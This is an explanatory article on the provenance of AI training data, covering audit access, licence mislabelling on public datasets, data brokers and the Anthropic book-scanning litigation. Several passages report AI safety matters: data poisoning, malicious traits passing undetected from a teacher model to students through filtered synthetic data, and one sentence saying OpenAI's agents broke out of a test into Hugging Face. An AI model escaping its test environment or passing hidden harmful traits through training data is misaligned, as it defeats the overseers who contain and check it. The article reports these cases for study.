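# Training data supply chains and the limits of outside AI audits

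## What data provenance is, and what an outside auditor can see

Training data is the material an AI model learns from, including web pages, books, computer code, images, recordings, and answers that people write for the purpose. Provenance is the record of where that material came from, who held it, and how and on what terms the developer acquired it. An outside auditor is a person or body, independent of the developer, that checks the developer's claims. Developers of large models publish little of the provenance record, so an auditor often starts with a finished model and a few sentences of description. What the auditor can establish depends on the exact claim in dispute and on what the developer or the law allows the auditor to see.

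A large language model learns in two main phases. In pre-training, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and adjusts its weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment of text. In post-training, the developer adapts the result with smaller, more specialised material, such as model answers, human rankings of competing answers, and tasks with checkable solutions. This further training is usually called fine-tuning. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) places both phases in a longer supply chain, in which people and organisations produce data, aggregators scrape or buy it, and processors clean and structure it before training begins.

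A pre-training corpus holds a vast number of items, many from authors who never dealt with the developer. Post-training data more often has an identifiable maker, though a contractor may stand between the maker and the developer, and some of it is synthetic, meaning that another model wrote it. In either phase, the data itself reveals little about where it came from. A text file that has passed through five intermediaries can look exactly like one that came straight from the publisher. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that data can also be copied without loss and moved on an ordinary hard drive, whereas the computing power for training needs large, visible buildings.

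### The record for a single document

A complete provenance record for an in-copyright novel in a pre-training corpus would begin with the source: the title, the edition, and the party that supplied the copy. It would then give the acquisition route, which is how the copy reached the developer, whether by purchase, licence, scraping or piracy. It would also give the rights basis, which is the legal ground on which the developer says it may use the text, such as a licence, a copyright exception or consent. A receipt for the book is evidence of the acquisition route, but it does not establish whether the developer may train on the text. For example, a developer may buy the paperback in a shop, scan it, and rely on a copyright exception without asking the author.

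The record would then list the processing steps, such as scanning, text recognition, filtering and removing duplicates. Removing duplicates can break the chain of provenance without anyone noticing. If the corpus already holds a scraped copy of the same novel, the software may keep that copy and discard the scan, leaving a receipt for a file that no longer exists. Finally, the record would list the dataset versions that contained the surviving file and every model the developer trained on them.

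Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose that developers keep provenance information in a running, tamper-evident ledger. For pre-training, the ledger would record at least the source, collection method and licence of each component of the corpus, the filtering and deduplication policies, and the dataset versions used. It would also show who approved the training run and who granted exceptions for particular sources. For fine-tuning, it would tie each run to a specific dataset version and the approvals behind it. They note that existing documents such as datasheets are snapshots, typically compiled by hand around a release. However, the ledger would describe components of the corpus rather than the individual documents in them, so an entry reading "book collection, licensed" might cover ten thousand titles and be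 wrong about a particular one.

Copyright is the most obvious reason to want the record. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) lists privacy among the issues that examining the data can help assess. It also notes that researchers who searched widely used training datasets found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Another reason is that if a benchmark's questions leak into the training data, a high score may reflect memory instead of ability.

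Another concern is poisoning, in which someone deliberately plants material to change how the model behaves. Hausenloy and colleagues think this could be easy, since an attacker need only alter pages that developers commonly scrape. In *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, Sherman (2025) writes that encryption and access controls do not solve the problem, and recommends filtering the data and vetting its suppliers. Auditors need different parts of the record for different concerns. They can look for leaked test questions with little more than the text, but to trace poisoning they have to know who could have altered the file in transit.

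### Three claims about one book

A dispute over the novel can depend on any of three claims. An inclusion claim is that the developer trained the model on the text, and a non-inclusion claim is that it did not. A claim of lawful acquisition is that the developer obtained its copy legally. Evidence that supports one of these claims may be useless for supporting another.

The novelist who suspects that a model was trained on her book can begin with access to the model alone. If it continues an obscure chapter word for word, that is probably not a coincidence. If it recites nothing, statistical tests can look for weaker signs that it was trained on the text. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) splits a long document into many passages and combines the small amount of evidence from each. Its case studies cover copyrighted books, scientific papers,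 synthetic text, and medical questions and answers, and the method can also flag suspicious items in a collection while controlling the error rate. Even a clear positive result doesn't show whether the words came from a bought paperback, a pirate library, or long extracts on a fan site.

It is harder to establish that a text was not used. A test can miss a text that went through training once and left hardly any mark. Casper and colleagues point out more generally that when an auditor can only query a system, a finite number of queries can reveal a fault but cannot, without further assumptions, guarantee that there is none. A developer who denies having used the novel would need to produce a full inventory of everything that entered pre-training and post-training. Somebody would have to search the contents for the novel's text, because the book may be under a wrong file name or in pieces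 inside a web crawl. The auditor would also need some reason to believe that the inventory is complete and belongs to this model, which is probably the most difficult part.

An auditor can learn almost nothing from a model about whether its training data was lawfully acquired. If two developers trained on identical text files of a novel, one made from a purchased copy and the other taken from a pirate site, and the training runs were otherwise identical, the models would be too, and no test could tell them apart. The only evidence of the difference would be in invoices, licences, download logs and the memories of staff, and how much the difference matters legally depends on the country. Canary tokens, unique strings that reveal unauthorised use, are one partial exception. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that producers plant them, and a string that appears in only one edition could point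 to that edition, but a novel printed decades ago would not contain one.

So even after proving that the book was in the training data, the novelist may not know whether the developer did anything wrong. The developer may freely admit that the book was included and defend the purchase.

### Disclosure and verification

A disclosure is a developer's statement about its data, which nobody else need have checked. Verification means testing that statement against evidence the developer cannot freely choose or alter. Disclosures vary widely in detail. For its models o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI listed as its sources publicly available information on the internet, information it accesses through third-party partnerships, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* scored this account zero for data acquisition methods. The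 account may be true, but it is too general to show whether the corpus contains a particular novel.

More detail would improve the disclosure but would not verify it. A spreadsheet of ten thousand licensed titles is unverified until someone compares it with other records, such as the publishers' copies of the contracts. Statements that a developer makes privately to an auditor can be useful, but they are also disclosures. For example, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI attested to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

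*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products, which leaves outsiders dependent on what companies choose to reveal. It proposes that auditors check companies' safety and security claims against non-public evidence, and it grades the resulting confidence in four levels. Only at the top level could an auditor rule out material deception by the company, and the paper considers the top two levels not yet feasible. It also accepts that many details are legitimately confidential. Charnock and colleagues note that a full account of training data could reveal a developer's curation methods to competitors or help an attacker. Such confidentiality rules out publishing the evidence, but not necessarily letting an auditor read it in private and publish a conclusion, as financial auditors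 do.

A developer might one day prove mathematically that it trained a model only on a particular dataset, but the dataset could still be full of text with no known owner. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls verification of training "hollow without credible claims about the *data*" and cites the Data Provenance Initiative, which documented licensing and attribution problems across widely used datasets.

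### Who looks, and with what access

Members of the public can query a released model. Rightsholders mostly start with the same access, but they also know their own works and contracts. A hired auditor sees whatever its agreement with the developer allows. Regulators and courts may be able to compel a developer to produce records, within the limits of their legal powers.

Casper and colleagues wrote the standard description of what these parties might see, and borrowed most of its terms from software testing. The table applies their levels to the novel.

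| Level of access | What the auditor can do | Who may have it | What it can show about the novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | Any user of a released model | Inclusion, sometimes |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal values, such as the probabilities of words | Evaluators under an agreement | Inclusion, with finer measurements |
| White-box | Inspect all weights and activations, and fine-tune the model | Developer's staff; anyone, where the weights are public | Inclusion, but not the acquisition route |
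| Outside-the-box | Read training data, code and documentation | Auditors under an agreement; regulators and courts with legal powers | Any of the three claims, if the records are complete and genuine |

Researchers have long disagreed about how much access an audit needs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, partly because the results reflect how the system behaves in practice. Casper and colleagues consider it far too little. Their chart of audit techniques by level of access matters for provenance because it lists data evaluation as possible only with outside-the-box access, which means that even an auditor with all of the model's weights cannot do it. Their examples of outside-the-box information include training data and documentation, but they do not name the contracts, invoices or delivery records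 that a dispute over lawful acquisition requires.

An auditor can partly make up for limited access with other resources. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied three resources: depth of access to the audited model, number of queries, and size of the auditing network. More queries and a larger network helped more than deeper access in measuring how differently a model treats two groups. Access was decisive, however, when the task was to catch a developer who passes off the model's response to one input as its response to another. These trade-offs concern how a model behaves. Goyal and colleagues leave documentation and logs for later work, and it is hard to see how more queries could make up for a missing licence.

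In practice, auditors have had rather little access. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outsiders until recently often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Charnock and colleagues found in January 2026 that evaluators commonly had black-box access, limited and often unverifiable information, and days instead of weeks to do their work. External evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week, although under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers shared their most capable internal models and a good deal of non-public information, but they decided which of that information METR could disclose.

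In 2026 some auditors began working inside AI companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first such assessment, in March, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. A second followed in the summer, after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

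In November 2026 OpenAI announced a wider programme. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations that will examine alignment (whether models pursue the goals their developers intend), safeguards and monitoring. Apollo Research, one of the four, will place six people inside the company for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, another of the four, will get six weeks with a handful of models, selected internal evaluations, transcripts of earlier training and evaluation runs, and safety documentation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce may ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said that the scope was very narrow and that assessors could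 talk freely only with pre-approved staff. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects the arrangements to deepen.

These pilots do not cover where training data comes from. Transluce's list of materials includes no purchase or licensing records, and Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessments cover, at a minimum, the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls on those agents, and alignment. The earlier taxonomy of access by Charnock and colleagues does have a category for training data. At its fullest level, an evaluator would learn the proportions of the dataset, which human contractors worked on it and the rules for filtering it, and could run controlled searches. Those searches might settle whether the novel was in the dataset, but the evaluator would not learn who sold it from access at that level.

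## Who supplies training data, and where the record of origin is lost

Even the developer may not know who first supplied a text. Data can pass through several intermediaries before it reaches the developer, and at each hand-over the paperwork is more likely to be lost than the files. Some intermediaries have a commercial reason to keep the origin secret, and others never record it. An auditor with legal powers may be able to obtain a confidential contract, but those powers don't help where no record was made.

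### Public datasets and their labels

Much pre-training text begins with Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has been copying web pages since 2008 and gives the copies away. Its files keep the address of each page and the date it was copied. The address shows where the crawler found a text, but not who wrote it or whether the site had the right to publish it, so a chapter of a novel posted on a fan site is recorded under the fan site's address. Sites also change their terms, and a compiler who keeps the text but drops the date can no longer show what the site allowed when the page was copied. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers and lawyers, examined 14,000 web domains behind three popular corpora and found a surge of new restrictions within one year.

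Other compilers filter, merge and rename such material and upload it to Hugging Face or to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and then somebody else repackages it. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *The Data Provenance Initiative* that after a few rounds of this, the original sources are often lost or little known. Volunteers read about 500 academic papers to recover them. Even so, 7% of the datasets drew on web scrapes whose makers had not disclosed what they scraped.

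That audit, from October 2023, is still the best measurement of how reliable the labels on public datasets are, although it describes the field as it was three years ago. It covered 44 widely used collections containing 1,858 datasets, all for fine-tuning. For each dataset, the annotators gathered every licence reported by the hosting sites and the accompanying paper. They then looked for one that the dataset's authors had given to the data rather than the accompanying code, and classified the result by whether it allowed commercial use. Where a dataset had several licences, they used the strictest. The table compares their findings with the labels on three hosting sites.

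| Hosting site | No licence shown | Label agrees with the audit | Label too permissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 43% | 29% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 35% | 27% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 54% | 16% |

The annotators did their own search and found no licence for about 31% of the datasets, so more than half of the gaps on the sites were avoidable. The last column includes restricted datasets for which a site showed no licence information. Explicit permissions were also unreliable. Hugging Face marked 462 of the datasets as open to commercial use, but the audit confirmed this for only 176. It found no licence from the authors for another 164, and non-commercial or academic-only terms for the remaining 122. Mahari and colleagues think that contributors often mistook a project's code licence for a licence on its data.

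The audit counted OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence, which is debatable and makes the mismatch look larger. Only 12% of the datasets from 2023 lacked a licence, down from 50–80% before 2022. But the audit counted a label as correct if it matched the licence the dataset's compiler chose, and many compilers had downloaded text that other people wrote. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video*, the Initiative's follow-up of December 2024, traced nearly 4,000 datasets back to their sources. Fewer than a third of the datasets had restrictive licences, yet over 80% of the source content in widely used ones came with non-commercial restrictions.

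Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, traced licence labels from datasets to the models trained on them and on to 24,076 applications that use those models. In 62.3% of the resulting 232,270 chains, at least one item had no declared licence. When a chain began with an unlicensed dataset, the model had a definite licence 88.8% of the time, even though nobody had supplied the dataset's missing licence. A tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of these cases.

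Restrictive terms rarely reached the end of a chain. Share-alike terms, which require adaptations of a work to be released on the same terms, survived in 739 of 15,678 chains. Permissive licences survived in 95.1%. Jewitt and colleagues suspect that developers who cannot meet an upstream condition put a permissive label on their own work or leave the label off. But they counted labels, not breaches of law. Whether a model is an adaptation of its training data is a contested legal question, and if it isn't, a changed label may not breach any licence. In either case, someone reading the final label cannot tell whether anybody checked the upstream terms.

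The notorious example is Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from the pirate library Bibliotik. It circulated under the MIT licence, a permissive software licence, although no rightsholder had given permission. Jewitt and colleagues name Anthropic's Claude, Meta's LLaMA and BloombergGPT among the models trained on it. A Danish rightsholders' group forced its withdrawal in 2023, after the models had been trained.

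Researchers can study training data supply chains only because some people documented them. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 7.1% of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face had a tag naming their training datasets, and that 96.5% of the 3,338 datasets it examined had no licence file. Outsiders cannot run the same count on the largest developers' private corpora.

### Aggregators, brokers and scraping contractors

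A licensing aggregator collects rights from many holders and sells developers a single package. In *The One-Year-Old Startup Notching Data Deals For Model Makers*, Mascarenhas describes Protege, which links model makers with organisations that hold useful data. An aggregator can spare a developer from negotiating with a thousand small archives, but it also merges their terms. Suppose one archive licensed its recordings for three years and another excluded translation. Unless the aggregator tags every file with its source and conditions, the developer has no way to respect either limit, even with a valid invoice for the package. Aggregators seldom publish their contracts, so outsiders do not know how many tag files in this much detail.

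Data brokers buy and sell information about people they have no direct dealings with. They buy it from apps, shops, public registers and one another, and merge it into profiles that rarely show where each entry came from. California's Senate Bill 361, enacted in 2025, requires registered brokers to report whether they have sold consumers' data to a generative AI developer, or shared it with one, in the past year. A "yes" does not identify the developer or the people whose data was involved, and few public records link a named broker to a named model.

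Scraping contractors collect web pages for clients, often through many internet addresses, which makes it hard for a site to tell who is visiting. In October 2025 Reddit sued three such firms, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy, together with the AI search company Perplexity. Reddit alleged that the three had taken its users' posts from Google's search results. According to the complaint, Reddit planted a test post that only Google's crawler could reach, and within hours Perplexity's product could reproduce it. SerpApi and Perplexity rejected the allegations, and the dispute is more about search answers than training. But if Reddit is right, a log of the collected pages would list Google as the source of posts that Reddit's users wrote.

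### Labelling and expert-data firms

Labelling firms used to sell mostly simple work, such as drawing boxes around cars in photographs. The newer ones recruit doctors, lawyers and writers to produce questions, answers and marking schemes for post-training. Such a firm may well hold the best provenance record in the supply chain, because it has to pay the people who write the data. The developer does not necessarily get that record, and may receive only the answers, with or without a worker number.

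Mercor, one of the largest of these firms, counts Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among its customers. In March 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Another group, Lapsus$, claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data and published samples that appeared to include Slack messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Unconfirmed reports suggested that customers' datasets and details of their secret projects had also leaked. Mercor did not answer Nolan's questions about the hackers' claims.

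Soon after the breach, Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and two other customers, OpenAI and Anthropic, opened investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The article also reported a class action affecting more than 40,000 people. By July Mercor had lost its business with Meta because of the breach, though investors were discussing doubling the company's valuation, according to Dina (2026) in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*.

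The breach helps explain why developers insist on secrecy. A marking scheme for legal answers reveals what a developer wants its next model to do, and a supplier with several competing clients holds several such schemes. Mercor is also looking for clients among Chinese developers, according to two unnamed people quoted in The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. Suppliers also guard their client files from one another. In September 2025 Scale AI, a rival backed by Meta, sued Mercor over trade secrets. In its complaint, Scale alleges that a former executive copied over 100 confidential files, some on Scale's plans for a major client, and passed them to Mercor, according to Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025).

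Paid experts sometimes submit existing work instead of writing something new. OpenAI and a data supplier, Handshake AI, asked contractors to upload real documents, spreadsheets and code from past or current jobs, each paired with the request that had prompted it. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, which relays a report by Wired, adds that contractors got a tool called "Superstar Scrubbing" to help them remove private or proprietary details. This precaution is sensible, but it also removes the evidence of who owned the file. If a consultant deletes a client's name from a slide deck to protect the client, OpenAI cannot identify the deck's owner or ask for permission to use it.

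### The records of failed companies

AI agents that do office work need examples of it, and companies that close can sell years of records containing such examples. Spirit Airlines, an American carrier, shut down in May 2026 and auctioned its business records in bankruptcy. Google won with a bid of $10 million, and Mercor was the runner-up at $7.5 million, according to Bomey (2026), in *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents*. The dataset includes an estimated 100 million emails and half a billion Microsoft Teams messages, according to Smalley (2026), in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*. It also includes about 30 million lines of code but excludes Spirit's 97.5 million passenger profiles, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026). Spirit was marketing its customer list separately, according to CX Today's *Google’s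 Spirit Data Deal Raises $10MN Question*.

Google said it would receive no personal information, because a third party would de-identify the data first. Constantin (2026), in *Spirit Airlines data*, found that under the sale agreement of 14 August, Google could choose that third party, would pay for the work, and could review and comment on the process. Constantin saw nothing improper in this arrangement but did not think it resembled an independent audit.

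The agreement also required "referential integrity", which means that linked records must stay linked. If a flight attendant appears in a payroll table, a training file and 3,000 emails, the software could replace her name with the same code in all of them. These links make the data much more useful for teaching an AI agent how an office runs, but they also let anyone who recognises her in one email follow the code to the rest. Hong (2026) reported in *‘Adding insult to injury’* that the flight attendants' union objected to the sale. EPIC, a privacy organisation, filed a brief in support, noting that the employee data included payroll and disciplinary records and that some of it went back decades. According to Law360's *Spirit's Data Sale To Google Protects Consumers, Court Told*, a consumer privacy ombudsman was more satisfied and credited Spirit and Google with "consequential steps" to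 protect consumers.

Google then agreed to exclude medical data, drug and alcohol tests, disciplinary records and identity documents, and promised not to re-identify anyone. An independent assessor, chosen together with the union, will review the de-identified data. The union withdrew its objection on 9 November, and the judge approved the sale on 17 November.

The court record makes this one of the best-documented purchases of training data. Anyone can look up the seller, the buyer, the price and many of the terms. The record of origin stops there, because de-identification is meant to cut the link between a message and its author. A former employee will probably never find out whether a particular email of hers trained a model, and Google has promised not to try to identify who wrote the messages. An airline's mailboxes also hold much that the airline never owned, such as suppliers' documents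 and pasted news articles, and a record kept at the level of the purchase would list all of it as Spirit's.

Private sales may not leave even a court file. TechSpot reported that SimpleClosure, a firm that winds up start-ups, has launched Asset Hub, a platform through which founders can license source code, emails, documents and Slack messages. Prices can reach $100,000 or more, according to Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives*. The people who wrote the messages may have left long before the sale, and once the company has dissolved, there may be no one to ask what it was entitled to sell.

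### What a confidentiality agreement covers

Most of these deals include a confidentiality agreement, either as a separate contract or as a clause in the main one. The agreement defines the confidential information, which often includes the price, the terms and the existence of the deal. It also sets out what the recipient may do with the information and who else may see it, usually employees and professional advisers who need to. Standard exceptions cover information that is already public, that the recipient already had or worked out independently, or that a court or regulator compels the recipient to hand over. Before handing over information under compulsion, the recipient generally has to warn the other party, if the law allows. A publicity clause may bar each side from naming the other. When the deal ends, the recipient may have to return or destroy the material, and the confidentiality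 duties typically continue for some years.

Suppliers and developers have ordinary reasons for this secrecy. An archive that sold cheaply to one developer does not want the next one to know the price, and a labelling firm has to protect its workers' names. A developer that reveals it is buying thousands of hours of recorded Hausa also shows competitors what it is working on. Sometimes buyers also hide their identity from sellers, as when they order printed books in bulk anonymously.

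Agreements can also accumulate along a supply chain. If an aggregator has promised its sources anonymity, the developer has only the aggregator's word that the sources exist and consented, and can give an auditor nothing better. A developer that honours a destruction clause may delete the original delivery, which was the best evidence of what it bought.

### Hidden from whom

In the mildest case, the data's origin is hidden only from the public. The developer knows its supplier, keeps the contract on file and will show it to people with a formal reason to see it. A novelist can't find out where the developer got her book, but a competent auditor still could.

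The confidentiality clause may prevent a hired auditor from seeing the file. The auditor is not an employee of the developer and may not count as one of its professional advisers, so the developer could need the supplier's consent to share the file. The developer can avoid this problem by listing auditors as permitted recipients when it signs the contract. This is easy to arrange at the time, but years later the supplier has been paid and has no particular reason to agree. A developer that doesn't want to share the file can also use the clause as an excuse, and the auditor will find it hard to tell whether the obstacle is real without reading the clause.

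Regulators and courts can often override confidentiality agreements, since most make an exception for them. But officials have to know that a contract exists before they can demand it, and an order against a developer in one country may not reach an aggregator's files in another. An order also cannot recover anything the parties lawfully destroyed before it arrived.

The hardest case is when the developer itself does not know where its data came from. No subpoena, audit right or disclosure law directed at the developer can produce information it never had. The scrubbed slide deck is an example, as is a novel that reached the corpus inside a repackaged dataset with a permissive label. Developers commonly respond by asking the seller for a warranty, a promise that it had the right to sell the data, and an indemnity, a promise to pay if it did not. These promises settle who bears the loss without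 establishing the data's origin, and they may make developers more comfortable not asking about it.

An investigator could still trace the data back from the developer to the aggregator, then to the aggregator's suppliers, but only if every firm in the chain still exists and kept its records. Sherman recommends vetting suppliers, which makes sense for new purchases, and standards that attach origin information to the files would also help. Neither can restore origin information already lost in earlier transfers.

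### Synthetic data, and why reading the data is not enough

A developer without records of where its training data came from cannot make up for them by searching the data for personal details, malicious code or pirated books and discarding whatever looks wrong. This is clearest with synthetic data.

When a model generates training data, the details most easily lost are which model it was, what instructions it was given and what it was trained on. Legal terms get lost too. In the 2023 audit by Mahari and colleagues, 12.3% of the licences recorded were OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid using its models' output to develop competing models. Those terms are a contract with OpenAI's customers, and it is disputed whether they bind someone else who downloads the resulting dataset, so they may stop applying the first time the data changes hands. Mahari and colleagues cite WizardCoder, a model released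 for commercial use although its training data came from OpenAI's models under those terms.

Behaviour can also pass along the supply chain. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They removed every reply that was not a plain list and fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the original model chose the owl about 12% of the time and the student about 60%, although the fine-tuning data never mentioned an animal.

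A more worrying trait also passed from teacher to student. Cloud and colleagues took a teacher that had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code, and removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its lists. Its students still gave harmful answers to ordinary questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of a normal teacher. Traits also passed through code and written reasoning. Other language models could not reliably detect the trait in the data when the researchers asked them to.

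The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers contain no hidden message that any reader could decode. A mathematical argument in the paper explains why a shared base model matters. Suppose the student starts as the base model and the teacher differs from it by a small change in weights, Δ. Their outputs on any set of inputs then differ by roughly JΔ, where J is the matrix describing how much each output changes with each weight. One small training step to reduce the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The dot product of that direction with Δ is ‖JΔ‖², which cannot be negative, so imitating the teacher on any subject never moves the student away from the teacher's other traits and generally moves it towards them.

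The proof covers a single small training step, and the experiments used simple, artificial tasks, so they do not show how often this happens in commercial training. But the effect requires a shared base model, and developers often train a model on the output of another built from the same base. Anyone who fine-tunes a popular open model on synthetic data from the internet may be doing this without knowing it. To judge the risk, they would need to know which model generated the data and how its developers trained it, and a list of numbers contains neither fact.

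## Anonymous bulk buying of printed books

At least one AI developer has bought and scanned millions of printed books without the authors or the public knowing, even though a printed book should be easier to trace than a computer file because someone has to sell, pack and ship it. Court records describe that developer's purchases in detail. Booksellers suspect that other developers are doing the same, but beyond suspicion, the evidence consists of one tracked parcel and some company statements.

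### Project Panama

The developer is Anthropic, and the records come from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action that three authors brought in August 2024. The *Order on Fair Use* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what happened. Between early 2021 and July 2022, Anthropic downloaded over seven million pirated copies of books from Books3 and two larger pirate libraries, Library Genesis (LibGen) and Pirate Library Mirror. It later became less keen to train on them "for legal reasons". In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey sent an email or two to major publishers about licences, but let the conversations lapse. His team then approached distributors and retailers about buying printed books in bulk.

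Anthropic spent many millions of dollars on millions of books, many second-hand. Its contractors cut off the bindings, trimmed the pages, scanned them and threw the paper away, a process known as destructive scanning. Each book became a PDF file with an entry in Anthropic's catalogue.

The same court's *Order on Class Certification* (2025) explains how Anthropic chose what to buy. Its models had performed worse once it stopped training them on pirated copies, so it looked for books at least as good. Executives discussed what it would cost to buy everything in LibGen. Purchasing staff then filled a database with details of books the company wanted but had not yet bought, to avoid buying any twice. They relied heavily on the ISBN, the number that identifies a book's edition. Anthropic therefore had much of the provenance record that outsiders lacked.

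The buyer kept the project secret from the public, but the companies that sold and scanned the books evidently knew who their customer was. An internal planning document from 2024, quoted by Landymore in *Anthropic Knew the Public Would Be Disgusted*, reads, "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this." The document calls the effort Project Panama.

That document became public after the court's *Order on Sealing and Other Pending Motions* (2026), in which Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín rejected many of Anthropic's requests for secrecy. She released the quantities in a proposal for scanning work by a firm called Datamation because the scale of the project mattered to the case. She also let Anthropic withhold a good deal, including the prices and volumes for individual sources and parts of a purchase agreement, noting that some of those details involved third parties' confidential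 information. So even in the best-documented case, the public file does not show which dealer sold Anthropic a particular book.

### Why a receipt became valuable

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training of models on books was fair use, an exception in American copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. He ruled on narrower grounds that converting bought books from print to digital was also fair use, because Anthropic had paid for each copy, the scan replaced the paper original, and nothing suggested that anyone outside the company had received the file. Keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not fair use, he ruled, even if Anthropic went on to train models on some of them.

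Alsup's ruling doesn't establish that a developer has to destroy the books it scans, though press accounts often say that shredding them made the scanning legal. The shredding certainly helped the developer's case, since the number of copies did not go up. But Alsup compared the case with Google's book-scanning project, in which the paper originals survived and the courts still found fair use.

A developer that buys a paperback novel, scans it and keeps the file to itself owes the author nothing more under Alsup's reasoning, but one that takes an identical file from a pirate site may owe statutory damages of between $750 and $150,000. No test of the finished model can settle how the developer got the file, so the developer needs a receipt to show that it bought the book.

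The proof of purchase also needs a date. The US Copyright Office's summary of the ruling, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, notes that paying for an authorised copy did not excuse the earlier download of a pirated one. Because fair use is a defence, the developer has to prove it. Anthropic had given the authors' lawyers a spreadsheet showing the composition of its training data and then taken it back, and Alsup held the resulting gaps in the record against the company. A careful developer would therefore keep the invoice, the date and some link between the invoice and the scanned file. The ruling does not oblige it to show these records to anyone unless it is sued.

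The authors had asked to represent the copyright owners of scanned books as well as pirated ones. Alsup certified a class only for books downloaded from LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror, and Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion. The court's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), issued in July, covers 482,460 works at about $3,000 each. A writer whose book Anthropic bought and scanned, but never downloaded, gets nothing from the settlement. The settlement ended the case before any appeals court reviewed the fair use ruling. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) lists three notices of appeal against the approval. Law firms that want a share of the fees filed two, and a class member who objects, among other things, to the exclusion of books without a registered copyright filed the third.

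### Unidentified buyers

Ingram Content Group, a large book wholesaler, wrote to its publishers in January 2026 about a "growing trend" of AI companies buying physical books, potentially to scan them for training. Publishers Weekly printed the letter in full. Ingram considered such purchases legal in the United States but offered publishers a way to opt out. The letter is a company statement and names no buyer, though Ingram handles a great many wholesale orders. The opt-out covers only books that Ingram knowingly sells directly to AI companies, so it would not stop a developer that buys through an agent. Ingram also conceded that it may not know the purpose of a given transaction.

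ISBNdb, which runs a large database of information about books, appeared to be offering to act as such an agent. In July 2026, 404 Media's *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books* drew attention to its sales pitch for AI developers. The company advertised that it could source between 1,000 and 1 million printed books. According to TechSpot, it promised every client a strict confidentiality agreement covering the buyer's identity, strategy and acquisition targets. It also warned that "'AI company destroys two million books' is not a headline that generates sympathy." It recommended books from before 2022, which are free of text written by chatbots.

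Nine days after the report, ISBNdb said in a statement published by 404 Media that it had never bought, scanned or sold a book, for AI training or anything else. It said that the service had never existed and that the page had been "a test of market interest". Nobody has produced a customer or an invoice that contradicts this. The page is still decent evidence of what a firm in the book trade thought AI developers would pay for, including secrecy, but it isn't evidence that anyone bought a book.

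Booksellers were selling more. One dealer in uncommon titles, quoted by PC Gamer, had once hoped to sell 20 books a week and was now filling orders for hundreds. A manager at Alibris, an online marketplace, told sellers that "a couple of new bulk buyers" were behind many of the orders there. Sellers suspected AI companies because the buyers placed large orders with no common subject and ignored normal prices. That makes the suspicion reasonable but doesn't prove it.

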